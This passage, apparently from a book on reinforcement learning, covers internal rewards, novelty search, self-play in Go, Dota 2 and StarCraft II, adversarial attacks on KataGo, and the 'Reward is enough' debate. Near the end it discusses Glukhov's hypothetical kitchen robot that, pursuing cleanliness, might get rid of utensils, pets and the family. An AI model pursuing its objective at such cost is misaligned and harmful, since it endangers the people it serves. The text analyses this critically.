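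Sorg and colleagues added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action it took one step ago earns no bonus, while one it took ten steps ago earns 0.9. The bonus encouraged the bird to search the corridors systematically. The researchers then looked for the best balance between the bonus and the reward for worms. The bonus helped a bird with an intermediate planning depth, in some cases as much as planning two steps further would have. It did not help a bird that could not plan at all, or one that could plan eight steps ahead, which already behaved optimally.

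In a second experiment, the bird could plan any distance ahead, but it could see a worm only when standing on it and did not remember where it had already looked. With the designer's reward alone, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate one every 167. With the best internal reward, which gave the recency bonus nearly seven times as much weight as the worms, it ate one every 13 steps. A bird that remembered where it had looked ate one every 9.

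Unlike the potential-based bonuses of 1999, such a bonus can change which policy earns the most reward. This helps here because a bird that cannot remember where it has looked should never stop exploring.

The advice to reward only what the designer wants is safe for a learner that will eventually find the best behaviour, but these results show that a limited learner may do better by pursuing something else. Finding the right substitute takes a lot of computation, though, even in a small problem. The food-and-water world is a grid of 36 squares, and each reward tested in it is defined by four numbers. Giving each of the 3,240 rewards just one 75,000-step life would take 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues gave each of them many lives.

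### Evolution as the designer

Singh and colleagues intended their framework to explain where animals get their rewards. Evolution is the designer, reproductive success is F, and drives such as hunger, thirst and curiosity are R. This is the kind of two-level system Branwen's essay describes, with evolution as the slow *outer loop* and the animal as the faster learner inside it.

Every environment in the food-and-water simulation requires the agent to drink, so the search over rewards can build in a dislike of thirst, but the position of the water varies, so each agent has to learn it during its life. Similarly, Singh and colleagues think animals probably enjoy play and exploration because these activities helped their ancestors to reproduce.

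If they are right, an outer loop with one fixed criterion produced human drives. The simulations add a small working example to the earlier argument from evolution. In them, a search using one fixed F produced agents that valued water and opened empty boxes, but the agents did nothing close to taking up chess or stamp collecting.

The comparison also supports AlphaZero's recipe less than it may seem to. AlphaZero learns from the result of the game itself, with no outer loop searching for a more useful reward. Some designers in the 2020s did add an outer loop, and used it to find the learning rule as well. Evolution's criterion may be fixed, but what it takes to satisfy it keeps changing because an organism's rivals, prey and parasites evolve too. In self-play the opponent changes too, but only within the rules of one game.

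An outer loop also leaves the question of choice partly open. The agents in these simulations could change how they pursued food and water, but not the rewards they were born with. A person can decide to fast, perhaps because some other drive, such as a wish for approval or a clear conscience, outweighs hunger. The simulations don't test this.

### Search that ignores the goal

Some researchers doubt that evolution works by steadily pursuing fitness. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) cites biologists who argue that natural selection does not explain why life has become more complex, and that strong selection can prevent complexity from increasing. An improvement may require several changes that each make an organism worse off, and selection removes organisms with those changes.

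Lehman and Stanley call a problem *deceptive* when following the score leads away from the solution. They illustrate this with a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap, even though it looks like the direct way out. To get free, you first have to push them together.

In their main experiment, Lehman and Stanley used simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, which could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT started with very simple networks, made altered copies of the more successful ones and gradually added parts. The experiment compared three ways of deciding which networks were successful.

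The usual way is to reward closeness to the goal. If a robot finishes at distance d from the goal, its score is b − d, where b is a constant that keeps the score positive. *Novelty search* instead scores how different a robot's behaviour is from what other robots have done:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i)

The behaviour x is the place where the robot finishes, and μ_1 to μ_k are the k nearest places where others have finished. These others include the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were unusual in their time. The score uses squared distances, so a robot that finishes 50 units from all its nearest neighbours scores 2,500, while one that finishes in a crowded dead end scores close to zero. The distance to the goal doesn't affect the score and only determines when the program stops.

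As a control, they also tried giving each network a random score. They ran each method 40 times on two mazes, with these results:

| Score | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search also needed about a third as many trials as the search that rewarded closeness, 18,274 against 56,334 on average. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing networks at random.

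Lehman and Stanley attribute the difference to what they call *stepping stones*. The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, and the real route leads through places much further away. A search that rewards closeness to the goal fills up with robots stuck in the dead ends and discards those that have started along the real route. Novelty search keeps the robots on the real route because they finished somewhere new, and their descendants can go further. Once robots have reached all the easy places, the only way to score well for novelty is to navigate better.

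Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its robots covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when the score was distance travelled. A robot that has just begun to swing its legs tends to fall over, so it scores poorly on distance, but novelty search rewards it for falling in a new way.

Novelty search still uses a fixed formula for ρ, which its designers wrote before the search began. Only the set of earlier behaviours changes, so the formula rewards different things over time, as a reward for learning progress does. The maze result is therefore evidence against scoring a learner by its apparent distance from the goal, but not against training on a fixed score in general. AlphaZero's reward for winning doesn't measure apparent distance, since it is zero until the game ends.

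### Does novelty need a small world?

Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots by where they finished in an enclosed maze, which has a limited number of places to finish. Novelty search might work only when the range of behaviours is this small, or when somebody has picked such a convenient way to describe them.

Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls from the hard maze, which let robots wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could now get a high novelty score by leaving in a slightly different direction from the others, without learning anything about walls. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, with 2 of 100.

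But novelty search can still work when the range of possible behaviours is large. In another test, they recorded each robot's position 200 times during its run, which described its behaviour with 400 numbers instead of two. This gave robots vastly more ways to differ, yet novelty search still solved the enclosed maze consistently, without needing significantly more trials. They attribute this to NEAT trying simple networks before complicated ones. Aimless, chaotic paths usually require a complicated network, so the search reaches them late. They also argue that many tasks naturally limit behaviour, as physics limits how a robot can walk.

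This answers the worry about size better than the worry about choice. All 400 numbers were still positions in an enclosed maze, which are obviously relevant to getting through it. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in different places could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Someone has to decide which differences between robots count, and that takes some knowledge of the task.

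Lehman and Stanley do not present novelty search as a general replacement for objectives. They expect it to work poorly on tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like walls or physics limits what counts as new. It also doesn't reward refining a solution, so they suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to improve it. They also suggest rewarding novelty only in candidates that meet some minimum standard, just as organisms must survive long enough to reproduce.

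Lehman and Stanley also point out that a search for novelty can continue long after a robot has reached the goal, producing ever more elaborate robots that finish in slightly different spots. Each is new by the formula, but a person watching would soon lose interest. The same would happen with a program that composed chess problems by moving one irrelevant pawn at a time. They left the question of what separates an interesting novelty from a trivial one to future research.

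## 2016 to 2025: self-play in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Unlike the agent in the 20-choice chain, a program that plays Go against itself gets its first reward quickly, because one of the two copies wins every game. From 2016, researchers used self-play to build programs that beat the best human players. The Go programs soon needed almost no human knowledge beyond the rules, but researchers had to add some back for harder games.

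In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), programmers had never found good rules of thumb for scoring Go positions. Without them, the methods that worked in chess failed in Go.

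DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4 games to 1 in March 2016. It had first learned by imitating human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move, together written p, and an estimate v of the final result for the player to move, where 1 means a certain win and −1 a certain loss. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

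Before each move, the program searches ahead with 1,600 short simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in total. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to a running average for every move along the line. To decide which move to follow at each point, it picks the one with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found so far after that move, and U is a bonus:

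U = k · P · √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + N)

P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and k is a constant. The bonus is large for moves that the network likes or that the search has neglected. Suppose there are three possible moves, k = 1, and the search has made 100 visits:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
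| A | 0.6 | 84 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.3 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The next simulation tries C, even though it has the worst average, because a single visit is weak evidence. If C looks just as bad the second time, its total drops to about 0.13 and the search returns to B and A.

When the search ends, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities, π. In the example, π is 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01, compared with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the network's probabilities, p. Because the search looks ahead, choosing moves by π usually gives better play than choosing them by p. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to π, which gives it varied positions to learn from. After that it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities so that any move has a chance of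 being tried.

At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The program then trains the network on positions from its most recent 500,000 games, using the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result, the same simple loss as in the earlier chess example.

The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities, p, are from the search's, π. It equals minus the sum of π × log p over all the moves, which is 0.63 for the numbers above. If p matched π exactly, the term would be 0.48, its lowest possible value for this π. Reducing the term therefore trains the network to predict, without searching, the probabilities that the search took many simulations to produce.

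The last term is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in θ, multiplied by a small constant c, here 0.0001. It discourages extreme values that fit the training games well but fail in new positions.

A better network makes the next searches better, and these give the network better moves to imitate. The first term keeps this loop tied to the game, because the result z comes from the rules, whatever the network predicts. Samuel had worried that his checkers program could make its scores agree with each other by counting squares, and a network that only imitated its own search might go wrong in a similar way.

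After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55 per cent of them, it took over generating games.

### What came out of it

The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version that beat Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

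Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human experts. Learning from human games helped it at first but later held it back. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as beginners do. By 19 hours it was fighting over territory and over which groups would survive, though nobody had rewarded it for either. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. TD-Gammon had learned sub-goals from wins and losses in much the same way, but AlphaGo Zero did so without any hand-made features.

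Much of the program's strength still came from searching ahead during the game. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games, the full program scored 5,185. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, scored 3,055. The network had therefore not learned everything the search could find, and in a task where a program can't search ahead reliably, it would have to rely on the network alone.

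### One method for three games

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), removed most of what was specific to Go in AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of Go, in which a position stays equivalent when rotated or reflected. This is not true in chess. AlphaZero did not use symmetry, allowed for draws, and updated one network continually instead of testing each new version against the best one so far. It used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go.

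The program overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. These hours involved a great deal of hardware, including 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate games. The fully trained programs then played matches of 100 games:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
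| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

In chess AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. It made up for this by looking mainly at promising moves.

According to *Learning to Play*, AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. DeepMind used the same method for every game but trained a separate network from scratch for each one, and the chess network could not play shogi. A person who knows chess usually learns shogi faster because of it. These results show that one method can produce many specialists, but they provide very little direct evidence about general intelligence, defined here as competence at tasks a system was not trained for.

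### A curriculum that nobody writes

In self-play, the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so each side wins roughly half the games and small improvements show up in the results. A beginner who only played grandmasters would lose every game and learn little, while one who only played other beginners would soon win every game and stop learning.

OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* describes simulated robots that learned by competing against each other. In one wrestling task, a humanoid robot won by pushing its opponent out of a ring. At first the researchers also rewarded the robots for things like standing up, but they gradually reduced these rewards to zero. The robots learned to tackle, duck and feint without anyone having to think of these skills in advance and design exercises for them.

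In self-play, the rule for winning stays the same, but the problem changes with the opponent. A robot can beat an opponent that falls over by itself by doing little more than standing still, but to beat one that feints, it needs some way of telling a feint from a real attack. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) even contrasts self-play with optimizing an objective specified in advance, because every new opponent is a new objective. But each of these objectives is still to beat a certain opponent at a certain game. Self-play never leads a chess program to take up another game or to consider whether it should try to win.

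### What the recipe takes for granted

Self-play worked so well in Go, chess and shogi partly because these games meet several conditions:

- The program knows the rules exactly, so its search can work out what any sequence of moves leads to.
- Games are cheap to simulate. AlphaGo Zero could play millions in a few days, but no robot can screw caps onto millions of real bottles in that time.
- There are two players, and whatever one gains the other loses (a *zero-sum* game).
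- Both players see the whole board.
- Every game ends, and a program can compute the result.

Scoring self-play games took some work in Go. Human players stop when they agree on who controls which territory, and the usual scoring methods are not well defined if a game ends before then. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives every final position a definite result.

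The zero-sum condition matters because a copy of the learner gains by exploiting the learner's bad habits, whereas in a cooperative task the copy may share them. For example, two copies of a driving program learning to pass each other on narrow roads might settle on always keeping left and never collide in a million simulated trips. The program could then crash when it meets a driver who keeps right.

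Self-play in games like Go also has theoretical support. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies such that no player can do better by changing only their own. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average to any opponent. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that self-play provably reaches such an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything. In other games, such as poker, it can cycle through strategies without settling on an equilibrium.

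### Going round in circles

Self-play can go in circles, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a program starts by always playing rock and trains against itself. It learns to play paper, which beats rock, then scissors, which beats paper, and then rock again, which beats scissors. After three rounds of training the program is back where it started, although each version beat the previous one.

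In this game, "beats" is not *transitive*. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the term formally. Let u(x, y) be the average result of strategy x against strategy y. A game is transitive if u(x, z) > 0 whenever u(x, y) > 0 and u(y, z) > 0. In a transitive game, beating the latest version means also beating all the earlier ones, so self-play makes steady progress. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes transitivity, and that in a cyclic game a long series of local improvements can add up to no overall improvement.

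Such cycles often arise when players move at the same time or can't see everything. In a war game, for example, a very early attack may beat spending everything on the economy, which may beat spending heavily on defences, which may in turn beat the early attack. A program that trains only against its latest version could keep switching among these three plans forever without improving.

One remedy is to train the rock-paper-scissors program against a mixture of all its earlier versions. Switching from scissors to rock then no longer looks like progress, because the mixture still contains paper. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. No opponent can exploit this strategy, though it only breaks even on average.

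How much cycling between strategies matters in practice depends on the game. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games look like spinning tops, with many styles that beat each other in cycles among middling players and fewer as skill increases, so that very strong players can nearly be ranked in a single line. If so, cycles would be a nuisance early in training and then fade on their own.

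### Dota 2: rewards and scripts written by hand

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions in a typical game, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game and 150 in a Go game. It chose each time from at least 8,000 possible actions. Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings.

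In Dota 2, a reward for winning alone would arrive after 20,000 steps, most of which had little to do with the result. Berner, Brockman and colleagues therefore added signals for events such as collecting resources and characters dying (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Project members chose these signals at the start from their own knowledge of the game. To keep the game zero-sum, they subtracted the opposing team's rewards from each team's own. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding sub-goals in this way, but Berner and colleagues found the extra signals important for successful training.

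The program also relied on hand-written scripts to decide the order in which characters bought items and acquired abilities. OpenAI also simplified the game, for instance by allowing only 17 of its 117 characters. The program played 80 per cent of its training games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones, to avoid cycling through the same strategies or developing narrow habits.

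During the ten months of training, OpenAI changed the network, the inputs and sometimes the rewards, and the game's publisher changed the game. Restarting after each change would have been far too expensive, so the team developed ways to transfer the old network's skill to a new one, and did this more than twenty times. The reward was therefore fixed in the sense that people chose it, but they sometimes changed it during training.

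In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, by 2 games to 0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, partly to see whether creative opponents could find a weakness. The program won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. This figure counts as wins 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, often because they were losing. Without those games, the win rate is about 99 per cent. Twenty-nine teams beat the program, winning 42 games in total.

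So self-play could handle long games with hidden information, given enough computing power. But a designer again supplied many of the sub-goals, as in the work of the 1990s. A larger run might have done without them. Berner and colleagues thought the program would eventually play better without the scripts, but they had already reached their target.

### StarCraft II: human games and a league of rivals

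StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) began by imitating human games. A program that starts from random actions in StarCraft is very unlikely to develop a working economy by chance, let alone a sensible plan of attack, so imitating human games solved much of the problem of finding a first reward.

DeepMind then dealt with cycles by training a whole league of agents. The main agents trained to beat every agent in the league. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses, some in the current main agents and others in the league as a whole. An exploiter needed only one surprise attack that always worked, even if it was otherwise weak at StarCraft, because that attack forced the main agents to learn a defence.

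DeepMind tested the parts of this design by removing them. Agents trained without human data were far weaker, and a league with exploiters produced stronger agents than one without. The final version reached Grandmaster, the highest rank on the game's public server, with all three playable races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players there.

The league still uses a fixed criterion, since every agent is rewarded for winning games of StarCraft, but different agents have to beat different opponents. People chose this division of labour, just as they chose the rewards for Dota 2. Using human games is a larger departure from AlphaZero's method, because those games reflect the players' own sub-goals, including why they expanded, when they attacked and which threats they had learned to fear.

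### How to beat a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) searched for a strategy that would beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Go had seemed safe from the difficulties described above because both players see the whole board, the game has an equilibrium in theory, and the best programs were so strong that any cycles should have disappeared long before.

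"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an attacking program trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. In ordinary self-play, the search uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's moves. The attacker's search used KataGo's network instead. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than copy it. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

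The first attack made KataGo pass too early, since a game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo had a winning position by human standards, but it had left a few enemy stones in its territory. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, which KataGo had trained with and was set to use, territory containing enemy stones does not count. The attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against passing early stopped the attack completely.

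Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired version. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often notices the danger only one move before it loses the ring. More search helps, but not enough:

| Simulations per move by KataGo | Games won by the attacker |
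|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any person when it runs 4,096 simulations per move. Running 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. The result is a rock-paper-scissors cycle at a skill level where Czarnecki and colleagues would not have expected one. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program without computer help. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players used the trick against several other Go programs.

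### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. After some months, the original attacker hardly ever won. But Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50 per cent more training, and it won 47 per cent of games against the new KataGo at 4,096 simulations, using a slightly different ring. Each gain in its win rate took more computing power than it had against the unrepaired program.

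Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions, along with two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the kind of network that KataGo uses with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. They then trained new attackers against each result. With 65,536 simulations per move for the defender, the attackers did as follows:

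| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Self-play from attack positions (May 2024 version) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences made it easy to resist a fixed attack. After the nine rounds, for instance, an attacker trained from an earlier starting point won 81 per cent of games against a defender using 512 simulations per move, but only 4 per cent when the defender used 4,096. New variants kept getting through, however, and most of these still involved capturing a ring. One exception was a "gift" attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones and the rules then forbade it to take one back. In the discussion under *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, KataGo's developer confirms that the attacks on the nine-round defender and the transformer are still ring attacks.

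Tseng and colleagues name self-play itself as a likely remaining cause, though they leave open the possibility that the weakness is common to deep learning more generally. A program that plays only against a copy of itself may never see certain positions, because neither copy would play into them. This would be the same problem as in the driving example, though it was not expected in Go. The proof that self-play reaches an equilibrium applies to an idealised learner, and KataGo has seen only a minute fraction of possible Go positions. A league like AlphaStar's might find such attacks during training, and both groups of researchers recommend trying similar methods.

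Tseng and colleagues note that once someone explains the defence against the ring to a human novice, the novice will recognise rings of other shapes and sizes. KataGo saw many examples in training and still did not learn a general rule. It also can't adapt after a loss, because its network stays the same between games unless someone trains it further. This difference fits the critics' third premise, that people revise their rules of thumb as they go. But the fault lies in how KataGo learned, not in the goal it was given. Winning at Go is a clear goal, and the ring attack makes KataGo lose, so a fixed reward can register the mistake.

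No defence that withstands newly trained attackers appears to have been published since. Ordinary strong play is still far from enough to beat KataGo without an advantage. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it 2–1, but he had a two-stone handicap and five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds (信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). Shin began the deciding game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and won by 11.5, so KataGo gained about seven points over the game. The Hong Kong report describes a quiet contest over territory, without the sort of large fight that a ring attack involves.

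### Sutskever's change of view

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among the best-known advocates of self-play as a path to general intelligence. He co-wrote the post about wrestling robots, in which OpenAI said it expected self-play to become a core part of powerful AI systems. In a 2017 talk he compared self-play to human evolution. He suggested that once our ancestors had more to fear from each other than from lions, a little extra intelligence was always an advantage, however intelligent everyone already was. Agents competing in a complex enough society might face the same pressure and develop language and an understanding of other minds.

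The robots offered a small hint that skills learned through self-play could carry over to new situations. An OpenAI robot that had learned to wrestle stayed on its feet in simulated gusts of wind, which it had never met before, while robots trained only to walk fell over immediately. But the same post reported a problem that resembles the one later found in KataGo. Some agents had learned to counter their usual opponents so precisely that they failed against new ones, and the team had to train them against a variety of opponents.

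By November 2025 Sutskever had become much less enthusiastic about self-play. He told Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that it had attracted him because it uses computing power to create training material, without needing data. But he now considered its past forms, in which agents competed against each other, "too narrow", because they were good for developing skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy but not much else.

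This criticism is about what the contests test, and it is consistent with the results. Each program became extremely good at what its game rewarded, but none was useful outside that game. A contest that rewarded something broader might do better, and the evolutionary comparison always depended on a society much more complex than a wrestling ring. No one has built such a society, so the results from Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II don't test that part of the 2017 argument.

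Sutskever had reservations about self-play but thought it had found uses in other forms, such as debates between models, or one model trying to find mistakes in another's work. He also thought competition could produce variety. If several agents work on the same problem and can see each other's attempts, each has a reason to try something different. AlphaStar's exploiters also added variety, but the designers assigned their roles. Other researchers have changed the contest so that one agent sets problems for another to solve.

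## 2021 to 2024: the claim that reward is enough, and the replies

In 2021, four DeepMind researchers, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, made a more general bet on rich environments than Sutskever had. *Reward is enough* proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ...", that is, as helping an agent get as much reward as it can in its environment. On this view, squirrels see, remember and plan because doing so gets them food, and an artificial agent could acquire such abilities by maximising its own reward.

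The reward-is-enough hypothesis differs from the older reward hypothesis, which says that a reward can express any goal. For example, a designer who wants a program to recognise objects could reward it for each object it names correctly. The newer hypothesis is about the abilities an agent picks up while pursuing a single reward. A squirrel gets no reward for recognising objects, but it has to recognise nuts to eat. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Even if no numerical reward could express the goal of justice, an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles might still have to become very intelligent.

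### One reward, many abilities

Silver and colleagues argue that nobody would need to write separate objectives for vision, memory or language, because pursuing a single reward can require all of these abilities. A squirrel that tries to minimise its hunger has to tell good nuts from bad ones, choose places to bury them, remember those places and mislead other squirrels about them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to recognise utensils under glare and dried food, follow conversations well enough to predict the next mess, and persuade children to make less mess.

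Silver and colleagues draw their evidence from Go. Researchers had long treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate methods, and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all three from a reward for winning, and they worked together without a separate step to combine them. Silver and colleagues expect agents in richer environments to learn a wider range of abilities in the same way, almost regardless of which reward the designer picks. An agent that received +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, get people to help, quarry new pebbles and eventually found a company.

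Their argument has three steps:

1. In a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to get the most reward.
2. So an agent that gets the most reward has those abilities.
3. An agent that learns by trial and error can get close enough to the most reward.

Step 2 follows from step 1, but step 1 depends on how much the environment demands. Squirrels live in the same world as people and could get more nuts with a mechanical harvester, but they have never built one and survive on far fewer nuts. The argument therefore holds only for an agent that keeps pursuing more reward when it already has plenty, and that can find it.

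Silver and colleagues offer step 3 as a conjecture. They name no learning algorithm, and allow that a good agent might use one nobody has discovered yet. They also give no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need, and concede that learning would fail in some artificial environments. The 20-choice chain is close to being such an environment, even though its reward specifies the task perfectly. Pebbles are easier, since an agent can come across one by accident. But between picking up pebbles and founding a company, the agent may go through a long stretch in which its efforts bring no extra pebbles.

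### Objections to what the argument assumes

Roitblat called the hypothesis circular in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures how well an agent achieves them, then maximising reward takes intelligence by definition. Roitblat compared this to the medical student in Molière who explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. The charge is fair for step 2 but not for step 1, because step 1 could be false. An environment might contain a trick that earns a lot of reward with little ability, as in the example of the circling bicycle.

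Roitblat also pointed out that AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves and a method of search, so the program never had to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns. Reward could only select among the options they had provided, just as a mouse in a cave does not learn to fly, however useful flying would be. Roitblat thinks that a general intelligence would have to find its own way of representing a problem, and that selection by reward cannot do this.

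A reader replied under the article that nobody assumes a blank slate, and that survival and reproduction also shaped the built-in structure in animals. Silver and colleagues also allow for innate knowledge, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has learned anything. Selection can also build things that nobody specified. AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the legal moves, but it found new corner sequences by itself. But they also gave it the board, so the results from Go provide no evidence that reward alone would lead a program to find a new way to describe its problem.

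In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objected to the kitchen robot example. A robot that pursued only cleanliness might get rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, somebody would have to tell it beforehand what it must not do, and check those rules again whenever the family got a new pet or had a baby. The robot could not safely learn the rules by trial and error, because the errors would include killing people. Silver and colleagues suggest that human feedback could supply the reward, but this works only where mistakes do little harm.

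Still, a robot would need considerable perception, planning and social skill to get rid of a whole family. Glukhov's example is therefore evidence that cleanliness is a poor statement of what the family wants, but only weak evidence against the claim that pursuing cleanliness would produce such abilities.

Glukhov also doubts that reward explains what people do. A typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing, and many criminals would earn more from honest work. One could count a sense of calling as part of the innovator's reward, but with enough such additions, any behaviour would count as maximising reward. Silver and colleagues could reply that people learn from reward without maximising it, just as KataGo learned to win at Go and still lost to the ring attack. To test this reply, researchers would have to measure people's rewards without inferring them from behaviour.

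### The songbird

Steven Byrnes argued that even a bird needs more than one reward. Suppose a young bird learns its song by practising, and a circuit in its brain rates how good each attempt sounds. The obvious reward is one that is higher for a better song. But the bird also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise. For that decision, the reward for practising should be higher when the song is worse.

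Suppose a young songbird gets one reward for singing well and another for practising when its song is bad. If the quality of the song is a number q between 0 and 1, the two rewards are q and 1 − q. They add up to 1 whatever the bird sings, so the combined signal would not help it sing better. According to Byrnes, real birds solve this by sending different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward for a better song, and the part that chooses between practice and food gets more for practising when the song is bad.

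One answer is that a bird that could plan far enough ahead would not need the second signal. If a good song will attract a mate next spring, practice is worth the time now, even if it sounds bad. This fits Sorg and colleagues' simulations, in which birds that could plan the whole trip got no benefit from an extra reward. Silver and colleagues also mention in a footnote that an agent's internal reward may differ from the designer's goal, as long as it serves that goal. So the songbird example is a good argument against sending one reward to every part of a limited learner, but the designer could still judge the whole bird by a single criterion.

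Byrnes also argued that some parts of a brain should not learn from reward at all. A camper who wakes up to find a huge spider running towards them feels awful. If every part of the camper's brain changed to make that feeling rarer, the camper might learn to avoid spiders, but might equally learn not to notice them. Perception should instead learn from whether it is accurate.

Silver and colleagues allow their agents to learn from signals other than reward, for instance by predicting what they will observe. Byrnes granted that this combination could count as a more sophisticated kind of reinforcement learning. But allowing it makes the hypothesis weaker than the paper's title suggests, because one reward may be enough to define the task while the system learns much of what it knows from other signals.

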